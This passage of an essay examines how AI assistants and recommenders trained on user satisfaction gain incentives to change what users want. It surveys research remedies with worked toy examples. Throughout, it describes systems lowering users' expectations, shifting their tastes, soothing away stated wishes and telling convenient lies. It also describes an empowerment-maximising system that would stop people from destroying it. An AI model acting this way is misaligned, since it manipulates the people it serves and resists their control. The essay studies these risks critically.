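Even if users approve of such conversations, a company's training does not necessarily reward them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed how likely the chosen reply was to be disempowering. On these prompts, the preference model did not favour disempowering replies, as users seem to, but it did not penalise them either.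 The prompts were artificial, and the team did not test a preference model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which would have shown more directly how users' approval affects an assistant.

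## Can the incentive be removed while the target stays subjective?

The simplest remedy would be to forbid a system to change its users at all, but that would rule out some of the most useful things an assistant can do. A good teacher leaves pupils interested in subjects that used to bore them, and a therapist tries to change how clients think and react. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason for building a tutoring or therapy program. A workable remedy has to remove the reward for making people easier to please but still allow changes like these.

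One of their examples shows why that is hard. For health reasons, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to override either her earlier wishes or her present ones. It may even have caused her to change her mind, because an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, even though the result might horrify her earlier self.

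### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One is real-time reward, which adds up the person's judgements of each moment, using the standards she holds at that moment. The last column of the table applies each objective to Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom a system could nudge off the couch to exercise. Except under the next-step objective, the entries are for a system that looks at least three steps ahead.

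| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Bob and Diana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Each step's score from the person as she is at that step | She is the one living through it | Influences both |
| Final | Every step's score from the person as she is at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Influences both |
| Initial | Every step's score from the person as she was at the start | Nothing the system does can change the judge | Leaves both alone |
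| Natural shifts | Each step's score from the person she would have been by then without the system | It allows for growing up | Leaves both alone |
| Privileged | Every step's score from one version of her that the designers trust | It works if they trust the right one | Depends on the version |
| Next step only | The present person's score for the next step | Later responses earn nothing | Leaves both alone |
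| No influence | The real-time score, using only policies that leave her development unchanged | It rules out influence by definition | Leaves both alone |
| Unanimity | No single total: every version of her must like the policy at least as much as inaction | No version of her loses | Leaves both alone |

The five objectives that protect Bob from conspiracy theories also leave Diana on the couch, because the two cases have the same numbers. Each objective has further faults of its own.

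### Judging by who she was

Scoring all outcomes by a person's initial preferences tends to lock those preferences in. If Bob already believed the conspiracy theories when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep showing them to him. If he stopped believing them, it would lead him to believe them again. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a client who approved of his own unhealthy thinking might encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone who is locked in may ask to stay that way.

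Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot helping someone in a cooking game. She can put onions into pots or carry finished soups on plates, and she comes to prefer whichever job she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions is easier to please. A robot with a real-time score would gain by blocking the plates until she took up onions. Suppose instead that she initially cared only about plates and the robot used that initial preference. It would then gain by keeping her away from the onions, even when adding one would help the team, because a single onion would shift half her interest to onions and she would do less of what she originally wanted.

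More surprisingly, this objective can push someone away from the preferences it uses as its standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt their example from a passage about Parfit's own life. From age 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile, and he asks whether his earlier desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

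In the adapted version, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it and rate each further step of that life at −10. Suppose, for illustration, that before he becomes a poet, he rates each step of a poet's life at +10. After ten steps as a poet, the system has earned 100 points by his initial preferences, while his ratings at the time total −100. The system makes him a poet because his earlier self wanted that, and it gets no reward for making him hate poetry.

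Another of their examples shows the mechanism more clearly, though they admit it is less plausible. A man drinks one unit of water a day and thinks he should drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to drink two only by convincing him that he needs three. His original self would be content with the result, but he is now anxious and rates it at −5, compared with −1 for his life before the system intervened.

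### Judging by who she becomes

Scoring by a person's final preferences avoids lock-in but rewards persuasion. Influencing Bob was worthwhile only at three or more steps with a real-time score, but one step is enough with a final score, because the converted Bob judges his own conversion and approves of it.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training assistants is close to this objective, because people compare replies after they read them. An assistant can then gain from anything that makes the reader favour its reply, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out awkward information.

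The case for final preferences depends on people growing wiser. Parfit argues that someone who expects to grow wiser should give more weight to what she will later value, but he notes that people also lose their ideals and their judgement. He remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. If a system benefits from a person's later opinions, we have even less reason to assume they are better than her earlier ones.

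Giving past, present and future values equal weight does not easily solve the problem. Parfit discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Equal weighting would require him to take values he now finds worthless as seriously as those he holds. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational for anyone who regards values as more than tastes.

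### Other judges, and no judge at all

Under the natural-shifts objective, the therapy client could outgrow his unhealthy thinking if he would have done so anyway, but the system would get no credit for helping him reach values he would never have reached alone. The objective also fails in Derek's case. Without the system he would have kept longing to be a poet, so that longing remains the standard for judging outcomes, and the system still makes him a poet.

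A privileged version might be the person as she would be with full information or without common reasoning errors. Using that version as the target would apply the informed-desire theory of welfare. Someone has to decide which version to trust. If the designers trusted the ambitious Derek, the system would make him a poet again.

Scoring a system only on its next step makes it less capable and still allows clickbait. A ban on influencing users is safe, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, it permits only inaction.

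Unanimity is their own proposal for allowing good influence without having to define it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that a version $\theta$ of the person expects to give policy $\pi$. The policy is acceptable only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

for every version $\theta$ that some policy could produce. Among acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. A piano teacher would pass if her pupil wanted lessons and would still approve of them in every state of mind the lessons could lead to. If the pupil would rather not practise, her present self vetoes the lessons, however grateful she would be later.

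People who will probably never exist also get a veto. If a system could turn Alice into someone who distrusts doctors, that possible Alice could block reminders about her check-ups. Inaction always satisfies the rule, and in Bob's and Diana's cases it is the only policy that does. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when inaction is a system's only acceptable policy, its designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

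They conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Cutting the path through the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to train a system that can still act on a person but gets no reward for the results of changing her. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. They remove the reward for influencing a user's beliefs, so designers don't have to specify which beliefs she should have.

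Their simplest illustration is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. A path-specific objective scores each action as

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}),$$

where $a$ is the action, $Z$ is the delicate part of the world (here, where the person stands) and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is what $Z$ would have been after a default action $\bar{a}$. By default, the person stays on the path. In the calculation, pushing therefore opens nothing, and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does use the short way, so it still adapts to changes that it didn't seek.

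The same method would work on Ana's score, $S = 5 + c - e$, if the operator knew its parts. If the score always used her original expectations, $e = 6$, lowering her actual expectations to 5 would leave it at 3, while improving her circumstances $c$ from 4 to 5 would raise it to 4. The system would then gain only by improving her life. But Ana reports a single number, so the operator has to work out what she would have reported if her expectations had not changed. It can't find out by asking her, because they have changed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these hypothetical effects without further assumptions. In a simulation, the designers can calculate them.

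They tested the idea on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built, where readers become more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate and compared three assumptions about the default, namely that interests stayed as they began, developed by a simple rule, or developed as they would under random recommendations. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the change in readers' interests, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more of it by the end.

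None of the three stopped users' interests from shifting. Even completely random recommendations shifted them, and accurate ones did so faster, because a good predictor keeps showing people the same topic. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless too, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. Whether people's tastes are stable in this way is an empirical question. If the articles that most interest a reader also radicalise her, a recommender will radicalise her without any incentive to do so.

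Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate. In this experiment, the team did not count readers' loyalty to the site, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. As the team intended, none of the methods noticeably changed how loyalty developed. A company that made the same choice for a real feed would leave its system free to build habits, and building habits is among the easiest ways to raise an engagement score.

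### Penalising change in a simulated feed

An operator could also keep the ordinary score and add a penalty for unwanted changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste and each item's content are directions on a circle, and the closer the two directions are, the more engaging the user finds the item. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees and gradually adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule the team adapted from an economic model. Users whose tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

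The penalised recommender's reward has three equally weighted parts, each measuring engagement with the recommended items. The first uses the user's present tastes, the second uses her initial tastes, and the third uses the tastes she would have developed "naturally", which the team defines as under a random recommender. Moving a user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy raises only the first part and usually lowers the other two. The table shows the average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

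| Training | Engagement by present tastes | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users' tastes to one spot on the circle. Their final choices had no value when judged by their initial tastes. Even the short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction, though less far. The penalised long-horizon recommender kept tastes much closer to where they started.

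It did well in the last two columns partly because the team had trained it on them. Its loss of 2.21 points of engagement, or about 30%, is more informative. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

A real operator can't read users' tastes directly, so the team also trained recommenders without that information. They first trained a model on 7,500 recorded ten-step sessions to predict how users' tastes would change, then trained the recommenders on users simulated by the model. The penalised recommender still scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 when judged by users' initial tastes.

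The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's score at 1.28 by initial tastes and 2.05 by natural ones, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but an operator who relied on its estimates would have thought the unpenalised one fairly harmless.

The team designed the setting so that a long-horizon system would exploit its users, and assumed they knew how people with given tastes choose between items. The experiment shows that a penalty can work when designers can describe users this well, but real people change for many reasons that never appear in a feed's records.

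### What would have happened anyway?

Both the penalty and the path-specific objective need an account of how a person would have developed without the system. In the 2022 paper, the ideal is a user who could see and consider everything available, with no recommender choosing for her. Nobody has data on such a person, so the paper approximates her with a user who gets random recommendations.

A random recommender still influences users. If 60% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed is 60% gossip, and some users will acquire a taste for it. The baseline therefore depends on what people upload. In the simulation, random and trained recommenders pulled users' tastes towards opposite attractive spots. A random feed also differs from having no recommender, since people would then find things through friends, critics and their own curiosity.

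The right comparison may also depend on what the system is for. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, because a pupil left alone is the wrong standard for teaching. It adds that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path includes addiction, violence or the effects of discrimination. A penalty for leaving that path would discourage the system from helping.

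### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that no baseline can separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones. Many people welcome changes that a recommender causes, so a system has to know the user's meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, to tell the difference. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, since he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a recommender that gradually changed his tastes and be trapped by one that kept them fixed.

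People also care how their preferences change, and may object to a change made without their permission. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change the user and ask her beforehand. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that a user who doesn't see herself as a lover of 1970s musicals can say so before the system acts on that inference.

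Requiring users' consent would help most with large, sudden changes. A feed usually changes people a little at a time, and a user can't usefully consent to each video that will shift her tastes by a thousandth. She would have to consent to a direction, such as "more politics over the next year", and the system would have to predict that direction correctly.

The philosopher Nora Ammann approaches the same problem by looking at how a change comes about. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, her series of online essays, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, makes the same case. Freezing everyone's values would not meet this requirement, because it would prevent legitimate changes.

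Ammann contrasts two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann provisionally judges such a change by how far the person directed it herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person, Finley, learns to love jazz because a recommender keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to change, and the feed may have made it harder to stop and think.

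An operator can partly build this test into a product by letting users see where a feed is taking them and reset it. Turning the test into a score would be harder, because a system rewarded both when users remain able to leave and when they stay would score highest with users who can leave at any time but never want to.

### Five constraints, and Ana again

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is the most recent attempt to combine these ideas. The system still tries to improve a person's estimated well-being, but only with policies that meet five constraints. Kanwal and Tran don't test the constraints on people or in simulations, and they don't specify the measurements or limits. The constraints can still be applied to the system that lowered Ana's expectations by truthfully reminding her that many people manage with less.

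| Constraint | What it requires | Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | Passes if she stops wanting a better job at every level |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she doesn't reject what happened | Passes, since she is content |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Depends on the limit and the baseline |
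| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't grow | Passes, since the reminders are true |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her future options | Depends on how certain the system is |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final score, because it comes from the person after the system has changed them. Kanwal and Tran mention that endorsement over a longer period could replace a single verdict at the end. That would catch changes that people regret halfway through, but not a steady change like Ana's.

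Bounded influence does most of the work of protecting her. Its total limit adds up, over time, how far her preferences are from where they would have been:

$$\Delta_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T \leq B,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ and $B$ is the limit. If the system lowers her expectations by a point a month for four months, the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If it then leaves her alone and she stays as she is, each further month adds another 4. A lasting change therefore exceeds any fixed limit if the period is long enough. The same is true of a lasting love of mathematics, unless the baseline is a tutor who would have inspired it too. So the limit can't separate good changes from bad ones without a well-chosen baseline.

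### Changing what people want to want

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could set out to change users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with the users' approval. They expect this to be harder, because meta-preferences are more stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

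Ana's example shows what greater stability would achieve. The system needs 10 units of effort per point to improve her circumstances and 1 unit per point to lower her expectations. Suppose that she doesn't want her standards lowered, that the system must respect this preference, and that talking her out of it would take a one-time effort of 20 units.

| Rise in Ana's score | Effort by improving her circumstances | Effort by changing her mind, then her expectations |
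| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 10 | 21 |
| 2 points | 20 | 22 |
| 3 points | 30 | 23 |
| 4 points | 40 | 24 |

The system now does better by helping her if the gain is small, but by changing her mind first if the gain is three points or more. With these invented numbers, respecting her meta-preference weakens the incentive to manipulate her but doesn't remove it. Adding a preference about her meta-preferences would weaken the incentive further, but the system could try to change that preference too.

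The operator could ask Ana what kind of person she wants to be before the system has any contact with her, and never update the answer. The system would then gain nothing by changing her mind. But this is the initial-preference objective applied to a higher-order preference, and it would hold her for life to an ideal she might have good reasons to abandon.

The operator faced the same choice with Alice's instruction to refuse fast food, a meta-preference she had recorded in advance. The assistant weakened the wish behind it by soothing her worries about health. If the operator lets her cancel the instruction whenever she likes, the assistant can gain by persuading her to do so. If she can never cancel it, the instruction binds her even when she changes her mind for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The operator could compromise by accepting a cancellation only after she has spent several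 weeks without the assistant. This would filter out passing moods and short-lived persuasion, but it would let through any lasting change, whether the assistant caused it or Alice reached it by herself.

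## Would an objective list remove the incentive?

The remedies tried so far keep Ana's responses as the target and are meant to stop the system from gaining by changing them. An operator could instead ignore her responses and score the goods in her life. The target would then be her circumstances, $c$, without her expectations, $e$.

| What the system does | Effort | Subjective target, $5 + c - e$ | Objective target, $c$ |
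| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowers her expectations by 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowers her expectations by 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Improves her circumstances by 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Lowering a user's expectations takes as little effort under an objective list as under a subjective target, but it no longer raises the system's score. A system with limited effort would therefore put all of it into improving her circumstances.

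### Goods that count whether or not she wants them

If objective-list theorists are right about what benefits people, changing how much someone wants a good doesn't by itself change how much of it she has. *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that a life full of pleasure and fulfilled desires could still be a poor one if it lacked things like knowledge, friendship and achievement. The complacency pill would therefore do very little to help a system meet such a target.

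Because people in bad conditions can be content, Sen proposed judging how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. This measure would count a woman's malnutrition even if she felt fine. An official paid for each household with clean water would have gained by running the programme that Nussbaum saw in Andhra Pradesh, while one paid for satisfaction would not. An objective target can even reward a system for making people less content, if discontent leads them to improve their lives.

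The philosopher Richard Arneson began as a subjectivist. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) recounts that in 1989 he equated welfare with getting what one would prefer after calm and fully informed deliberation. He then considered people whom injustice has damaged so badly that they would still endorse their meagre desires after such deliberation. His original theory implies that these people live well if they get the little they want. Partly for this reason, he defended an objective list in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). He came to hold that wanting or enjoying something is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to benefit a person. In his example, Samantha writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem makes her life better anyway.

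A system that changed Ana thoroughly enough could leave her in the same condition as these damaged people, but an assessment based on a list of goods would stay the same.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that nothing can be good for a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it. The second is that whether she *has* a certain good depends on her attitudes. Objective-list theorists deny the first claim, but they can accept the second, and for friendship they more or less have to. So something can be good for a user whatever she thinks of it, and a system may still be able to give her more of it by changing how she thinks.

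### How changing her can still pay

Friendship requires affection, so a target that counts Ana's friendships rewards a system for influencing her feelings about people. Few would object if the system helped her see that a shy colleague who likes her is good company. It would be worse if the system made her devoted to someone who only pretends to like her, though a careful target would not count that as a friendship.

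Achievement is easier to exploit, because achieving something means succeeding in an aim. Suppose Ana sets out to learn four languages and learns one. If the target is the share of her aims that she achieves, she scores 25%. If the system persuades her that one language is enough, she scores 100% without learning any more. This is as objectionable as lowering her expectations about her job, and for the same reason. The operator could give harder achievements more weight, but somebody would have to judge how hard they are. Fletcher's list also includes pleasure and happiness, which bring back the original problem directly. Arneson's list includes some kinds of subjective satisfaction, and he thinks nobody has a satisfactory level of well-being without a certain amount of it. The system could raise that part of the score by lowering Ana's expectations, if she feels better as a result.

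Many objective goods are also hard to measure without asking people about them. If a survey asks Ana how many close friends she has, the system can raise her answer from two to five without changing her social life, by persuading her that anyone she messages weekly is a close friend. That makes the score worthless. The change may do Ana little harm, but she may find out in a crisis that three of the five won't help. Her answers to questions about outward facts, such as who drove her to hospital last time, would be harder to influence.

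Improving Ana's knowledge or character means changing her, as teaching her Spanish would. Most such changes are unobjectionable, so the operator mainly has to watch how the system causes them. For instance, a score based on vocabulary tests would go up if the system frightened her into studying. Character, which Fletcher's list covers under virtue, is a harder case because a system rewarded for making Ana more patient might teach her to put up with insults. Her score would rise either way unless the operator had already worked out how patience differs from submission.

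Ana's wants can also affect $c$ through her choices. Suppose $c$ counts pay, working conditions and prospects, and Ana has turned down a job in another city because she wants to live near her father. The job would raise $c$ by 2. Finding an equally good job nearby would take 20 units of effort, while making her care less about her father would take 2 units and lead her to accept the offer.

| Route to the better job | Effort | Change in $c$ |
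| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one near her father | 20 | +2 |
| Weaken her attachment to him | 2 | +2 |

Her attachment to her father isn't in the target, but it affects which job she takes, and so her score. In a causal influence diagram, the direct path from her attitudes to the reward is gone, but a path through her behaviour remains. Most people would seriously object to this change. Yet the programme in Andhra Pradesh also worked by changing what people wanted, and so does a personal trainer who gets Diana to exercise. A system could take the method much further and gradually remove every interest that doesn't raise the score. If Ana plays the guitar badly and for fun, and her list doesn't include that, the system can raise her score by getting her to spend the time on Spanish.

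Finally, a system can exploit the measurement without manipulating the person. If the operator treats fewer doctor's visits as a sign of better health, the system can make appointments harder to book. Ana's visits then fall from six a year to two because she can't see a doctor when she needs one. Her wants are the same, and her health is no better.

Better measurement would help with the miscounted friends and the missing appointments, but not with the job in the other city, because that job really is better by every standard the target includes.

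### Counting what she is able to do

The operator could give credit for the job offer itself, whether or not Ana accepts it. If the target counts her options, an open offer earns full credit even while she stays near her father, so the system gains nothing by weakening her attachment to him. Counting options is close to Sen's idea of capability. Several groups of AI researchers have developed such targets, usually called "empowerment".

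Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020, *AvE*) aimed to help people without guessing their goals. Their software is designed to increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, so that she can reach whatever outcome she wants. They tested a simplified version successfully by having people share control of a simulated machine with it.

The standard measure comes from information theory:

$$\max_{p(A)} I(A; S'),$$

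where $A$ is the person's action, $S'$ is the state that results, and $I$ is their mutual information, or how much knowing one of them reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways $p(A)$ in which she could choose. If Ana stands before two doors that lead to different rooms, her empowerment is 1 bit, and with four such doors it is 2 bits. If both of two doors lead to the same room, it is zero, because her choice makes no difference.

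Because this measure is hard to compute, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) and later work use "effective empowerment", which leaves out the maximum and measures the influence of the actions a person tends to take, so the score depends on the person's habits. If Ana always takes the left door, her action is fully predictable and her effective empowerment is zero, even though the right door is open. If she chose by tossing a coin, it would be 1 bit. A system that maximised this quantity could therefore gain by disrupting her habits, which the original measure would not reward.

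Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long block of code and then have to repair it because the assistant guessed wrongly what they wanted. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was, then trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred it to the comparison assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but they accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With simulated programmers, it increased the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained baseline.

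So a target based on people's options can produce a useful assistant. The study provides less evidence about whether such a target protects people from being changed. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant only on existing text, so it was never rewarded for a live user's reaction and had no chance to learn how to influence users. Its safety in this respect comes at least as much from this training method as from the target.

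Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a target that depends less on what people happen to do. They revised it in Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. With the parameter they recommend, a person's power is

$$\log_2\left(C_1^2 + C_2^2 + \dots + C_n^2\right),$$

where $C_i$ is the probability that she would attain goal $i$ if she pursued it, reduced somewhat if it would take her a long time. Someone who could attain any one of four goals for certain has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If she had only a 50% chance with each, she would have $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities favours goals she can reliably attain over ones she might attain with luck.

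The sum covers every goal a person might have, and the system has no information about which ones she has and doesn't try to infer them. If Ana stops wanting a better job, "get a better job" stays in the sum with the same value. Of the targets proposed for AI systems so far, this one follows the argument for objective goods most closely.

Heitzig and Potham work out how a system with this target would probably behave. It would offer people a manageable number of options, because people choose badly from very long menus. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks once. It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, since it expects that they could do less without its help.

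Heitzig and Potham also admit that the system might give people false beliefs about one another. Imagine two fishermen who share a lake and will both overfish it unless each thinks the other is counting his catch. If the system falsely tells each that the other is counting, the fish survive and both men keep more options. The system gains by changing what they believe, much as it could by changing how Ana feels about her father. Many people would object to the lie even though both fishermen benefit. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system when people's beliefs about others differ from its own predictions.

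They expect some gaming too, because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, so an action may look empowering without being so. The system therefore takes high-scoring actions more often than others, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. The 2025 paper concludes that such a target might be safer than maximising people's utility directly. That judgement rests on theory, and the 2026 paper leaves experiments to later work.

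More options for one person can mean fewer for another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't find one. They trained simulated assistants to maximise one user's effective empowerment in small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes and a bystander who had their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a comparison assistant. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by adding up everyone's power and giving the least powerful people the most weight. Yang and colleagues' simulated people follow fixed rules, so their experiment can't show whether an assistant would learn to change them either.

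A target that ignores what Ana wants gives the system no reason to make her stop wanting a better job, but it also doesn't count it as a loss if she stops wanting one as a side effect of something else the system does. She could have every option in the formula without being interested in any of them.

### Goods that leave a person cold

That possibility underlies the best-known objection to objective lists. Fletcher quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him at all. If a theory held that the only goods were living in a certain kind of community and doing a certain kind of work, it would imply that people who had both were doing very well even if they hated their lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that being deeply loved doesn't make a misanthrope's life better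 if he thinks the love worthless.

Arneson accepts the consequence that Railton finds intolerable. In another version of his example, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but Stoic philosophy has convinced her that such attachments make a life worse. She is content for other reasons. Arneson finds it hard to believe that the relationship fails to benefit her just because she disapproves of it.

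Fletcher instead chooses goods that no one can have while remaining indifferent to them. His list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and he argues that each contains some favourable attitude, such as affection or the pursuit of an aim. This lets him answer Railton without saying that things are good *because* people want them. But a system can raise the score by changing those attitudes, as in the example of the four languages, so a list protects Ana less the more fully it meets Railton's objection in this way.

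Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, thinks Fletcher's answer is incomplete, because someone can find himself in a friendship he never wanted, even if he now wishes his friend well. Reichlin relies on what usually happens when people try the goods on the list. Shy people who are persuaded to make friends generally find that friendship improves their lives, and people who took their health for granted miss it badly when they fall ill. He also doubts that Samantha could love anyone deeply without in some way endorsing the relationship. He grants that a few people may never come to value these goods.

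An operator should be careful with the idea that people can be brought to appreciate what is good for them, since Ana also came to appreciate her situation. Reichlin's version has a safeguard, because he judges goods by the experience of people in general, so changing Ana's mind about her job wouldn't make a bad job good.

Parfit ends his discussion with a compromise that philosophers call a hybrid theory. Hedonists argue that knowledge or love would be worth nothing to someone who took no pleasure in it and had no wish for it to continue, and they conclude that only the pleasure matters. Parfit replies that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Perhaps people benefit when they both have knowledge or love and strongly want it, but get little or no benefit from only having it or only wanting it.

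A target built on such a theory brings back some of the incentive. Let $a$, a number between 0 and 1, be the degree to which Ana endorses the goods in her life, and let the score be

$$H = c \times a.$$

Suppose $c = 4$ and $a = 0.5$, since she expected more. Then $H = 2$. As before, raising $a$ by 0.1 takes 1 unit of effort, and raising $c$ by 1 takes 10.

| How the system spends 5 units of effort | $c$ | $a$ | $H$ |
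| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing spent | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All on her circumstances | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| All on her attitude | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The system would therefore begin by making her fully content with the job she has. But it would gain much less this way than under the subjective target, because $H$ can never exceed $c$. Once she endorses everything she has, only better circumstances can raise the score, and each further point of $c$ raises it twice as much as it would have at the start. The system also gains nothing by making people love worthless things. If conspiracy theories have no objective value, Bob's enthusiasm for them is multiplied by zero.

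Whether the remaining influence is objectionable depends on what the person learns to endorse. Helping someone enjoy music she already has the chance to hear resembles good teaching. Teaching Ana to love a mediocre job is what the objective target was supposed to prevent, but the hybrid still rewards it as long as it is easier than finding her a better one.

Hybrid views that give endorsement a smaller role leave a system less to gain from changing what users value. Dworkin contrasted his own view with an "additive" one, on which goods count in full without endorsement and endorsement adds a bonus. Arneson accepts something like this, since he grants that Samantha would be even better off if she valued her poem. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes that a listed good should count unless the person would rationally reject it after reflection. Under that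 rule, Ana's lack of enthusiasm doesn't lower her measured welfare, so the system has no reason to make her keener. Changing her attitude raises the measure only when it overcomes a considered refusal. But people whose judgement has suffered the kind of damage Arneson described may be unable to refuse, so the rule protects them least.

An operator could also score the system only on improving people's circumstances, leave their endorsement out of the score, and let them refuse any improvement. Fletcher observes that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may force it on you. But each refusal by Ana would lower the system's score, so it would have an incentive to persuade her to accept, just as Alice's assistant had an incentive to talk her out of her instruction about fast food.

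Without a right to refuse, the system would be free to act against Ana's wishes for her own good. Arneson defends such paternalism in principle, as in seat belt laws, but he wants governments to use it sparingly. One of his reasons is that autonomy is on the list, and forcing a benefit on someone reduces her autonomy. He defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflection. A system with that definition in its target would have a reason to influence which goals Ana adopts. The philosopher Joseph Raz instead defines autonomy by a person's mental abilities, her range of options and her independence. His definition would be safer in a target, because most of it concerns what she can do and who controls her.

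### Who writes the list?

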